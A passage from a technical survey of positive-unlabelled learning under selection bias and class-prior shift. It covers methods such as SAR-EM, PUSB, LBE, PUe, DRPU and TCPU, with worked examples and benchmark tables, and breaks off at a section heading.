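Splitting the data this way is impractical with many propensity attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 groups, and a continuous attribute can't be split without losing information. Bekker and colleagues therefore fit two models together, one for the posterior f(x) and one for the propensity score, with an EM procedure called SAR-EM:

1. Train a classifier that treats the unlabelled examples as negatives, and use its output to fit a first propensity model.
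2. For each unlabelled example, compute the probability that it is positive, f(1 − e) / (1 − f × e). For labelled examples this probability is 1.
3. Retrain the classifier with these probabilities as weights, as in Elkan and Noto's weighting method.
4. Retrain the propensity model to predict which examples have labels, weighting each example by its probability of being positive.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the likelihood and the propensity scores stop changing.

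For an undiagnosed patient with mild symptoms, the correct models give 0.625 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.125), or 57%. This matches the table, where 80 of the 140 undiagnosed people with mild symptoms are ill. If the classes overlap, the final classifier may not be the best one for the fitted propensity scores, so Bekker and colleagues advise retraining it with the weighted risk.

They tested SAR-EM on eight datasets, ranging from 683 medical records to more than half a million records of forest plots. They added four artificial yes-or-no propensity attributes to each dataset. A positive example had a 20% chance of being labelled if it had none of the four, 40% if it had two and 80% if it had all four. They averaged 25 runs per dataset, using five splits into training and test data with five random labellings each. All methods used logistic regression.

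SAR-EM had a significantly better average rank on AUC than the SCAR methods based on KM2 and TIcE, and than a classifier that treated unlabelled examples as negatives. That classifier sometimes beat the SCAR methods. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR method is meant to classify the right share of examples as positive, so if it picks the wrong ones, it produces false positives as well as missing real ones. The classifier that treats unlabelled examples as negatives is more cautious and only misses positives.

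SAR-EM also recovered the propensity scores with a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset except the mushroom one. That threshold is a weak standard, because the scores all lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so guessing 0.5 for every example would give an error of at most 0.09. But many of the errors were very close to zero. The test was also favourable because SAR-EM was given the attributes that affected the labelling.

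### Conditions that fix the propensity score

Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, criticise SAR-EM because it maximises the likelihood of the data, and infinitely many wrong propensity scores have the same likelihood as the true one. One of them is e = 1 for every example, which treats all unlabelled examples as negatives. They also prove that the conditions that make the class prior identifiable under SCAR, such as irreducibility or a region that contains only positives, aren't enough to identify an unrestricted propensity score.

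They give two sets of sufficient conditions. Under "local certainty", the features determine the class, so every posterior is 0 or 1. The propensity score of a positive is then the probability that an example with its features has a label. Any classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples can estimate this probability. The condition suits photographs, where an object is either in the picture or not. In the patient example, assuming local certainty would mean treating everyone with symptoms as ill, which would put the class prior at 27%.

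The other set allows the classes to overlap but requires some region with only positives, and assumes that the propensity score is proportional to the posterior, e(x) = k × posterior. This is the "probabilistic gap" scenario, in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to have a label. The label probability is then k times the posterior squared. In the region with only positives it equals k, its highest value, so

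posterior = √(label probability / highest label probability)

For mild symptoms this gives √(12.5% / 72.7%), or 41%. SCAR with the same highest value gives 17%, and the truth is 62.5%. The estimate is closer than SCAR's but still wrongly below 50%, because doctors in the example neglect mild cases more than the formula assumes.

### Keeping the ranking and giving up the probabilities

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) assumes only "invariance of order", meaning that the more likely an example is to be positive, the more likely it is to be labelled if it is positive. The probability that an example is labelled is the product of these two probabilities, so it ranks examples in the same order as the posterior. The paper's method, PUSB, learns a score with this order, rather than the posterior itself, by comparing how common each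 example is among the labelled positives with how common it is in the population. It then sets the threshold so that a share π of examples counts as positive.

In the patient example, severe symptoms correctly rank above mild ones, and mild ones above none. PUSB still needs π. A SCAR estimator would give 13.8% instead of 20% on the biased labels, so π should come from a source other than these labels.

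Flagging a share π of cases produces as many false alarms as misses, but it does not in general minimise errors. In the earlier bell-curve example with 10% positives, flagging 10% of cases gives an error rate of 7.8%, compared with 7.0% for the best cut-off. This loss is small if the ranking is right.

Kato and colleagues report that PUSB beat earlier PU methods on several real datasets. Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, also focus on the threshold instead of estimating propensity scores. They replace the order assumption with one they show is more general than several common assumptions, and report better predictions and shorter running times than the leading alternatives.

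### When labellers prefer the difficult cases

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Positive and Unlabeled Learning with Labeling Bias Estimation*, object that the order assumption may not match how people label. Annotators often choose the examples they are sure about, which fits the assumption, but a team may also ask experts to label the borderline cases because these are the most useful for training a classifier. If positives with a posterior of 60% have an 80% chance of being labelled and those with a posterior of 90% have a 40% chance, the overall label probabilities are 48% and 36%, the reverse of the order by posterior.

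Their own method, LBE, models the posterior and the propensity score separately and fits both with EM, without needing π. The simple version uses a logistic model for each. Gong and colleagues note in a proof that swapping the two models leaves the likelihood unchanged, because it depends only on their product. The data therefore can't determine which model is the posterior. That depends on where EM starts, and they start with a classifier that treats unlabelled examples as negatives.

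They compared the methods under two simulated labelling rules. Under the "clear cases" rule, a positive's chance of being labelled is proportional to the tenth power of its posterior, so one with a posterior of 90% is about 58 times as likely to be labelled as one with 60%. The "borderline cases" rule favours positives near the decision boundary. The table gives test accuracy when 40% of the positives had no label. Every method in it uses a linear model, and uPU and nnPU were given the true class prior.

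| Data | Labelling | uPU | nnPU | PUSB | SAR-EM | LBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey videos (fight or no fight) | Clear cases | 89.6% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Ice hockey videos | Borderline cases | 89.4% | 89.7% | 88.8% | 80.7% | 92.7% |
| Handwritten digits (odd or even) | Clear cases | 90.7% | 85.3% | 84.1% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Borderline cases | 88.0% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
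| Protein records | Real | 92.6% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.8% |

LBE is best in every row, but the results do not support the objection to PUSB. On both datasets and at all three shares of unlabelled positives tested, PUSB was more accurate under the borderline rule, which violates its assumption, than under the clear-cases rule, which satisfies it. SAR-EM did badly on the hockey videos, probably because Gong and colleagues let its propensity score depend on all the features, which removes the restriction it relies on.

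The protein records are the ones Elkan and Noto used. This is one of very few tests in which a real database, rather than a simulated rule, determined which positives had labels. In a single run, LBE beat nnPU, which ignores selection bias, by 0.3 percentage points. A version of LBE with a small neural network reached 95.8%, but none of the other methods had a comparable network.

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) has the same two-model form as LBE, as its title indicates. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, fit both models by minimising a single risk that depends on the posterior and the propensity score, while gradually identifying likely positives among the unlabelled examples. On 20 datasets, their method matched or outperformed the best earlier methods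 that estimate propensity scores.

Some methods drop the order assumption without estimating propensity scores. Gerych and colleagues mention two from 2020, one by Hammoudeh and Lowd and one by Na and colleagues. Na and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate new examples, to produce artificial versions of the unlabelled positives.

### Normalised weights for neural networks

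If every propensity score is too low by the same factor, the weighted count of positives is too high. With ê = 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the 20 mild and 80 severe diagnoses count as 200 cases each. Someone who knows that 200 patients are ill can scale both figures down to 100. PUe (2023) does this by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights and multiplying by the known class prior. Scaling does not correct errors in the relative sizes of the propensity scores. The SCAR estimate of 40 and 160 already adds up to 200, so PUe would leave it unchanged.

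In a revised version of *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit Bekker and colleagues with the weighted estimator, its error bound and the bias formula. The contributions they list as their own are the normalised weights, an analysis of the resulting errors, the estimation of propensity scores with deep networks, and the combination with uPU, nnPU and newer methods. The error bound they adopt also lacks the factor 1/e.

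PUe estimates the propensity score by training a network to separate labelled from unlabelled examples. A penalty keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labelled examples, because otherwise the network may memorise the data and score labelled examples near 1 and all others near 0. The network learns the label probability, which equals the propensity score only when the classes don't overlap. In the patient example, it would learn 12.5% and 72.7% for mild and severe cases instead of 20% and 80%. After normalising, the weighted diagnoses count as 119 mild cases and 81 severe ones, which is much closer to the true 100 and 100 than the SCAR figures are.

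Wang and colleagues tested PUe on images. On MNIST, where the positives were the even digits, 65% of the 2,500 labelled images were zeros and 3% were eights. The labels on CIFAR-10 were similarly uneven. They also tested PUe on brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for which the true propensity scores were unknown. The table gives the accuracy of three methods with and without PUe. Dist-PU uses the class prior to stop a classifier from predicting too many negatives.

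| Data | uPU | uPU with PUe | nnPU | nnPU with PUe | Dist-PU | Dist-PU with PUe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.2% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 79.3% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Alzheimer's scans | 63.5% | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 70.5% |

PUe helped every method, but the gains shrank from MNIST to the brain scans. On the scans, nnPU gained only 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation between runs of 0.6 to 0.9 points. On MNIST, leaving out the normalisation lowered nnPU with PUe from 92.5% to 91.0%, so the weights themselves account for much of the gain. Supplying the true propensity scores made little difference. When the labels were evenly spread on CIFAR-10, Dist-PU scored 91.9% without PUe and 91.8% with it, so the correction did almost no harm where it wasn't needed.

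### Extra information about the labelled examples

The labelled positives sometimes come with a measure of certainty. Radiologists, for example, score how likely a finding is to be cancer. This can replace the assumptions about e(x), because the product formula above gives

1/e(x) = posterior / label probability

A classifier trained to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples estimates the denominator, and the score gives the numerator. The weight is 62.5% / 12.5% = 5 for mild symptoms and 90.9% / 72.7% = 1.25 for severe ones, as in the first example.

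*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to train a classifier to maximize AUC. It compares the weighted positives with the whole population instead of with the negatives. A random positive scores higher than another random positive half the time, so the positives in the population add only a constant, and neither π nor c affects which classifier is best.

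The scores needn't be accurate probabilities for the best classifier to rank examples correctly, as long as a higher score means a higher posterior. Labelled examples with features x occur in proportion to p(x) times the label probability. Weighting each one by its score divided by its label probability leaves p(x) times the score, so the best classifier ranks examples by the score.

Kumagai and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% were positive. Only one positive in ten had a label, which left 25 to 100 labelled examples. On the image data, they made some kinds of positives more likely to be labelled than others. On the tabular data, the chance of being labelled depended on a distance between examples. The table gives the AUC averaged over the class priors.

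| Data | nnPU | Unlabelled treated as negative | PUSB | AUC training under SCAR | New method, all scores set to 1 | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.898 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.950 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.597 | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.482 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.864 |
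| Diabetes | 0.523 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.693 | 0.734 |
| Blood | 0.485 | 0.541 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.529 | 0.551 |

Treating the unlabelled examples as negatives beat nnPU on five of the six datasets, which agrees with Bekker and colleagues' finding for SCAR methods. On three datasets, nnPU ranked examples slightly worse than random guessing. PUSB beat nnPU on all six, but AUC training that ignores selection bias beat PUSB on SVHN and CIFAR-10, so the training objective mattered as much as correcting for bias.

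Kumagai and colleagues also tested the probabilistic gap method of Gerych and colleagues. On every dataset, its AUC equalled that of treating unlabelled examples as negatives. This follows from the formula, because taking a square root doesn't change the order of the examples.

The scores in this table came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, twice as many as in the PU training set. Anyone with that many labels could train an ordinary classifier instead. In a second test, the scores came from the votes of several human annotators. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the new method's AUC with these scores was 0.599, almost the same as the 0.600 it reached with all scores set to 1, because the annotators' average score for the labelled photographs was close to 1. On clothing images, the human scores raised the AUC from 0.819 to 0.829, but AUC training under SCAR, which uses no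 scores, reached 0.832.

Records of how labels arise are another source of information about the propensity score. In their first paper on SAR, Bekker and Davis describe doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. The propensity score is then the chance of being tested multiplied by the chance that a positive result enters the record. In *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023) study the same structure in recommendation systems, where a user can respond only to an item that the system has shown. If a system shows an item to 25% of the people who would like it and 80% of those respond, the propensity score is 20%. A company that logs what it shows can estimate the 25% directly, so it only has to assume or measure the 80%.

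### Testing for selection bias

Methods based on SCAR are simpler, so it is useful to know when the assumption holds. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) treats this as a statistical test of whether e(x) is constant. A direct check would compare the labelled positives with a random sample of all positives, but no such sample is available.

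Labels and features alone can never rule SCAR out. In the patient example, the data would be the same if only 100 people were ill and all of them had been diagnosed, which satisfies SCAR with c = 1. A test therefore needs another fact or assumption about the positives. If a health survey showed that half of all ill people have mild symptoms, then under SCAR about 50 of the 100 diagnosed patients would have mild symptoms, and chance would rarely make the number differ from 50 by more than 10. The actual number is 20, so the hospital could reject SCAR.

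If labelling also depends on something missing from the data, such as health insurance, SAR does not strictly hold. The weighted risk is still unbiased if the propensity score e(x) is the average chance of a label among all positives with the same features, because the classifier uses only those features. But e(x) may then be harder to model, and knowing how insured patients get their diagnoses doesn't directly give its value.

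### Class proportions from biased labels

Most of these methods aim to produce a classifier, and PUSB and PUe need the class prior as an input. *Class prior estimation with biased positives and unlabeled examples* (2020), by Jain and colleagues, estimates the prior from biased labels. According to Gerych and colleagues, the method assumes that the positives form clusters and that positives within a cluster are equally likely to be labelled. SCAR then holds inside each cluster, so the method can estimate each cluster's share of the population separately, and the shares add up to π.

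In the patient example, the clusters are the mild and the severe cases. If some cases in each cluster had features that no healthy person shares, the two estimates would be 10% each and the total would be the correct 20%. But the method can't separate the ill from the healthy within each group from symptoms alone, so the largest shares that fit the data are 16% and 11%, a total of 27%. Separating the clusters removes the underestimate caused by selection bias, but overlap between the classes makes the estimate too high. Each additional cluster also needs its own region free of negatives.

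## Positive-unlabelled learning when test class proportions differ (from 2018)

uPU and nnPU estimate the error rate in the population that supplied the unlabelled examples. This is the right target only if people then use the classifier on the same population. Suppose a specialist clinic, where 70% of patients have a disease, trains a classifier on its diagnosed patients and a random sample of its records. A general practice, where 30% of patients have the disease, then adopts the classifier. The practice will get too many false alarms, because the classifier's threshold suits a population in which most people are ill.

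With full labels, the posterior correction would account for the change in class proportions. PU methods often don't produce a posterior to correct, because researchers commonly train nnPU with losses, such as the sigmoid loss, whose scores are not probabilities. EM and BBSE also can't be used without labelled negatives. The methods proposed for PU data since 2018 address both problems. They return to the SCAR assumption and also assume that the distribution of features within each class stays the same between training and test.

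### Class-prior shift as unequal costs

Suppose that, in the training population, a false alarm costs α and a miss costs 1 − α. The average cost of a classifier is

π (1 − α) × (share of positives missed) + (1 − π) α × (share of negatives flagged)

Its error rate in the test population is

π′ × (share of positives missed) + (1 − π′) × (share of negatives flagged)

The two shares are the same in both lines, because only the class proportions differ. The same classifier therefore minimises both quantities if the weights are in the same proportion:

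π (1 − α) / [(1 − π) α] = π′ / (1 − π′)

Solving for α gives

α = π (1 − π′) / (π + π′ − 2ππ′)

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama proved in 2018 that PU classification under class-prior shift is equivalent to PU classification with unequal costs. With these costs, the best decision is to flag an example when its training posterior is above α. Without a shift, α is one half. For the clinic and the practice, α = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84, so a false alarm counts 5.4 times as much as a miss, and the practice should flag only patients whose posterior at the clinic would be above 84%. For the earlier bell-curve example, with a shift from 50% to 10%, the formula gives 0.9, the same threshold as the posterior correction.

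The equivalence also covers a shift and unequal costs together. Suppose a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm at the practice. Minimising this cost at a class prior of 0.3 is the same as minimising the error rate at a class prior of

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Substituting 0.79 for π′ in the formula gives α ≈ 0.38. The heavy penalty for a miss outweighs the effect of the shift, so the threshold falls below one half.

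Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama assume that the training and test class priors are both known. They consider the case where no test data are available at training time, so the test prior π′ has to come from another source.

### The shifted PU risk

Their first method rewrites the test error without negatives, as uPU does. The risk in the test population is

R = π′ E₊[ℓ(g)] + (1 − π′) E₋[ℓ(−g)]

The unlabelled examples still come from the training population, so the uPU subtraction with the training class prior gives the negatives' loss:

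E₋[ℓ(−g)] = {Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] − π E₊[ℓ(−g)]} / (1 − π)

Substituting this into the first line gives the shifted PU risk:

R = π′ E₊[ℓ(g)] + (1 − π′)/(1 − π) × {Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] − π E₊[ℓ(−g)]}

If π′ = π, this is the uPU formula. In the earlier example, 40% of the population was ill, and the classifier flagged 75% of diagnosed patients and 42% of the unlabelled sample. If 10% of people are ill where the classifier is used, its error rate there is 0.1 × 25% + (0.9/0.6) × (42% − 0.4 × 75%) = 2.5% + 18% = 20.5%.

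The term in curly brackets can again fall below zero when a neural network memorises its training data, and the nnPU remedy of replacing negative values with zero still works here. The factor in front of the brackets adds a new difficulty because it can amplify sampling error. When the proportion of positives shifts from 70% to 30%, the factor is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, so if sampling error raises the bracketed term by 3 percentage points, the estimated risk rises by 7 points.

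The shift can also make training harder. For the losses that made uPU convex with a linear model, ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g. The labelled positives' part of the shifted risk then becomes

(π′ − π)/(1 − π) × E₊[ℓ(g)] − π (1 − π′)/(1 − π) × E₊[g]

The second term is linear in the score. The first is convex if π′ is at least π, but if the class prior falls, its coefficient becomes negative and the term becomes concave. Convexity is therefore not guaranteed when a classifier moves from a specialist clinic to a general practice, though it is guaranteed for a move in the other direction.

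### Estimating a density ratio instead

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama's second method estimates how much more common an example is among the positives than in the whole training population:

r(x) = p₊(x) / p(x)

The training posterior is π r(x), so the rule "flag if the posterior is above α" becomes

r(x) > α / π = (1 − π′) / (π + π′ − 2ππ′)

For the shift from 70% to 30%, the threshold is about 1.21. Without the correction it would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

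One can fit the ratio by least squares without knowing either density. Let r* be the true ratio. Half the mean squared error of r over the training population is

Eᵤ[(r − r*)²]/2 = Eᵤ[r²]/2 − Eᵤ[r r*] + a constant

Weighting the population by r* turns it into the positives, so Eᵤ[r r*] = E₊[r]. The method therefore minimises

Eᵤ[r²]/2 − E₊[r]

Both averages are computed directly from the data, and no class prior appears. If the model is linear in its parameters, the problem is convex for any shift.

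One could also estimate the reciprocal, p(x) / p₊(x), but this is less stable because the reciprocal has no upper limit and is very large wherever positives are very rare. A posterior cannot exceed 1, so r cannot exceed 1/π, which is 1.43 at the clinic. In the experiment described next, with the correct π′ and a shift from 70% to 30%, estimating r gave higher accuracy than estimating the reciprocal on all six datasets.

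The ratio method is also easier to reuse, because a new π′ changes only the threshold. Minimising the shifted risk requires training a new classifier for each value of π′.

### Accuracy with a correct, half-correct and uncorrected class prior

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama compared the two approaches with 500 labelled positives and 2,000 unlabelled examples, 70% of them positive. Of the 500 test examples, 30% were positive. They supplied the true π and set the test class prior to 0.3 (the correct value), 0.5, or 0.7 (no correction). The table gives mean accuracy over ten trials. Its risk-minimising classifier used squared loss, and both classifiers used Gaussian kernels, which can represent curved boundaries.

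| Data | Ratio, no correction | Ratio, π′ set to 0.5 | Ratio, correct π′ | Risk, no correction | Risk, π′ set to 0.5 | Risk, correct π′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 82.1% | 88.7% | 86.4% | 69.9% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| ijcnn1 | 42.4% | 66.6% | 74.2% | 30.9% | 48.2% | 69.2% |
| MNIST (even or odd) | 72.6% | 84.1% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| susy | 44.2% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 36.8% | 72.8% | 74.7% |
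| cod-rna | 77.8% | 85.4% | 82.8% | 68.3% | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| magic | 60.3% | 73.6% | 75.8% | 50.1% | 68.9% | 72.9% |

Ignoring the shift greatly reduced accuracy on susy and ijcnn1, where the uncorrected classifiers were not far above the 30% accuracy of labelling every test case positive. The reduction was smaller on banana, where the classes overlap less and fewer cases lie between the old and new thresholds. Labelling every case negative would be 70% accurate, so the ratio method's corrected result of 74.2% on ijcnn1 is a modest success.

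A linear model trained on the shifted risk reached 87.3% on cod-rna, the best figure for that dataset, but only 70.2% on banana, where no straight line separates the classes.

The ratio method did better on four of the six datasets with the half-correct class prior than with the correct one, though the averages over all six were almost equal, at 79.2% and 79.5%. This is partly because accuracy changes slowly near the best threshold. In the bell-curve example with a shift from 70% to 30%, the best cut-off has an accuracy of 86.1%, setting π′ to 0.5 gives 84.1%, and ignoring the shift gives 77.9%. The halfway value therefore recovers three-quarters of the possible gain, and the remaining two-point difference is small enough for errors in the fitted ratio to reverse it.

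One such error is likely because the correct threshold of 1.21 is close to the ratio's upper limit of 1.43, and a smooth model fitted to 500 positives tends to underestimate a ratio near its peak. Setting π′ to 0.5 makes the threshold exactly 1, so if the model outputs 1 where the true ratio is 1.21, the wrong class prior gives the right decisions. This explanation fits the results, but Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama did not test it, and on ijcnn1 the half-correct value lowered the score by almost eight points.

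The half-correct value hurt risk minimisation more, lowering its average from 77.3% to 72.8%, mostly because of ijcnn1. For a shift in the other direction, from 30% to 50%, the ratio method averaged 73.4% without a correction, 78.0% with a class prior of 0.4 and 78.8% with the correct one.

### Training without any class prior (DRPU)

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama's methods still need two class priors that few users know. One could estimate both during training, but that requires test data at a time when nobody may know where the classifier will be used. Estimating them later may be impossible if privacy rules oblige the owner to delete the training data. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, proposed a method for this situation, DRPU (density ratio estimation for PU learning):

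1. Split the labelled positives and the unlabelled examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train a neural network r on the training part with the least-squares objective above.
3. Estimate π from the validation part. For each threshold on the network's score, divide the share of unlabelled examples above it by the share of positives above it, and take the smallest result.
4. Store the scores that mark off each share of the validation positives. The training data are no longer necessary.
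5. When test examples arrive, estimate π′ in the same way, using the test examples in place of the unlabelled ones.
6. Compute the threshold α/π from the two estimates and classify the test examples.

Suppose 30% of the validation positives, 21% of the unlabelled examples and 9% of the test examples score above some value. If no other value gives a smaller ratio in either case, the estimated proportion of positives is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7 in the unlabelled data and 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 in the test data, and the network flags examples with r above 1.21.

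Steps 3 and 5 are similar to best-bin estimation and make the same irreducibility assumption. DRPU requires a minimum share of the positives above the threshold instead of comparing upper confidence limits. With 500 validation positives, Nakajima and Sugiyama's formula for this minimum excludes every group that contains less than 31% of them. If all the remaining groups also contain some negatives, the estimate is too high.

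Step 2 also needs a safeguard like nnPU's, because a network that memorises its data can lower the objective indefinitely. A share π of the unlabelled examples are positive, so the true average of r²/2 over the unlabelled data is at least π times its average over the positives. DRPU enforces this limit with a constant a in place of π, which is valid as long as a is no larger than π. One can choose a without knowing π, by comparing the uncorrected objective on the validation data. In Nakajima and Sugiyama's experiments, every value of a was within 0.025 of the true π, and the value for CIFAR-10 was slightly above it, so the results don't show what happens when a is far from π.

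### How errors in the ratio affect classification

Nakajima and Sugiyama proved that a good ratio estimate leads to a good classifier after any shift. A wrong decision about an example costs at most the distance between its true posterior and α. The decision can be wrong only if α lies between the true posterior and the estimated one, so this distance is at most π |r* − r|. Let D be the root-mean-square error of r over the training population. The average extra cost is then at most πD. Converting the costs into an error rate in the test population gives

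extra error rate ≤ π D / (π + α − 2πα)

If π is 0.7, the classifier's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most 1.4 D without a shift and at most 1.93 D after a shift to 30%. With D = 0.05, these limits are 7 and 9.7 percentage points. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because only errors near the threshold change a decision. Errors in the two estimated class priors add a term proportional to their size.

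This flexibility comes with a slower guaranteed rate of learning. With n examples, the gap between the fitted objective and the best one shrinks like 1/√n, but D is proportional to the square root of this gap, so the limit shrinks only like 1/n^(1/4). Halving it takes sixteen times as much data. For nnPU with the sigmoid loss, the limit on the error rate itself shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Nakajima and Sugiyama explain that nnPU solves a narrower problem, since it only has to find one boundary rather than learn the posterior everywhere.

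These are upper bounds, so they cannot prove that DRPU learns more slowly, but an experiment without any shift also suggests that it does. Nakajima and Sugiyama gave both methods the true class prior and between 500 and 4,000 labelled positives. nnPU was better overall on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the two were comparable on MNIST when there were few labels. nnPU is therefore the better choice if π is known and the test class prior is certain to match the training one.

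### DRPU on images

Nakajima and Sugiyama then tested the methods under class-prior shift. They used 2,500 labelled positives and 45,000 to 50,000 unlabelled images for training, and 5,000 images for each test class prior. nnPU used KM2's estimate of π. PUa, which applies the non-negative correction to the shifted PU risk, used KM2's estimates of both class priors. VPU, the variational method that trains without a class prior, had no adjustment for the shift. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten trials.

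| Data | π | π′ | nnPU | PUa | VPU | DRPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.2 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.4 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.8 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 0.2 | 91.7% | 91.1% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
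| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 0.6 | 86.3% | 86.1% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 0.8 | 83.3% | 84.4% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 82.8% | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.4 | 0.4 | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.4 | 0.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.4 | 0.8 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 91.3% |
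| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 92.3% | 92.2% | 82.9% | 92.5% |

DRPU has the highest mean in eight of the sixteen rows and is never more than half a point behind the best method. VPU is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST when there is no shift, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when positives become rarer. VPU loses up to ten points when positives become more common.

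nnPU's results depend as much on KM2 as on the shift. On CIFAR-10, KM2 estimated a class prior of 0.4 with an average error of 0.14. nnPU's accuracy is much higher at π′ = 0.8 than at π′ = 0.4, where there is no shift, which suggests that the estimate was too high and the network flagged too many images. At π′ = 0.2 its 80.3% is no better than calling every image negative. PUa has the right formula for the shift, but it hardly improves on nnPU in any row, because it depends on two KM2 estimates instead of one.

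DRPU estimated the class prior more accurately than KM2 in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and class prior. At a class prior of 0.8, the average errors were 0.05 for DRPU and 0.29 for KM2 on MNIST, and 0.15 and 0.49 on Kuzushiji-MNIST. However, KM2 used less data than DRPU, with 2,000 examples of each kind, compressed to 50 features.

The methods hardly differed in how well they ranked the images:

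| Data | nnPU | PUa | VPU | DRPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.966 | 0.961 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.935 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.958 |

These AUCs come from the test sets with 60% positives, but AUC does not depend on the class prior. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, nnPU and DRPU have the same AUC, yet at π′ = 0.2 their accuracies are 81.9% and 91.4%. On CIFAR-10, VPU ranks images as well as DRPU but is almost ten percentage points less accurate at π′ = 0.8. DRPU's advantage over these methods therefore comes mostly from a better threshold. *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022) similarly notes that a wrong class prior in DRPU shifts the predictions but keeps their order. For someone who needs only a ranked list of cases to check, DRPU offers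 little over VPU.

### Estimating the test class prior from distances (TCPU)

DRPU must train a network before estimating π′. *Class prior estimation for positive-unlabeled learning when label shift occurs* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) presents TCPU, which estimates π′ from the samples alone, using the fact that the training and test populations are mixtures of the same two classes.

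Suppose 60% of ill people are tired, 45% of the clinic's patients are, and 25% of the practice's patients are. Each population lies somewhere on the line between "all ill" and "all healthy". The clinic is 15 points away from the ill group and the practice is 35 points away. A population's distance from the ill group is proportional to its share of healthy people, so

(1 − π′) / (1 − π) = 35 / 15 ≈ 2.33

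If π is 0.7, the share of healthy people at the practice is 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7, so π′ is 0.3. The rate of tiredness among healthy people doesn't have to be known in advance, because it can be calculated from the clinic's figures. It is 10%, since 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Replacing tiredness with a classifier's decision gives the counting method BBSE, with the false alarm rate calculated from π.

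A single feature may be almost equally common in both classes, which would make both distances tiny. TCPU therefore uses a kernel, as KM2 does, to turn each sample into a point that reflects the whole distribution. Let P̂₊, P̂ and P̂′ be the points for the labelled positives, the training population and the test examples. With unlimited data, the three points lie on a straight line. Sampling error moves them off it, so TCPU measures how far P̂′ is from P̂₊ in the direction of P̂:

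π̂′ = 1 − (1 − π) × ⟨P̂ − P̂₊, P̂′ − P̂₊⟩ / ‖P̂ − P̂₊‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, and the denominator is the squared distance between the training population and the positives. Both can be computed by adding and subtracting average similarities between pairs of examples, so the estimate needs no training or search. The formula does not restrict the estimate to values between 0 and 1.

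### What TCPU guarantees and what it assumes

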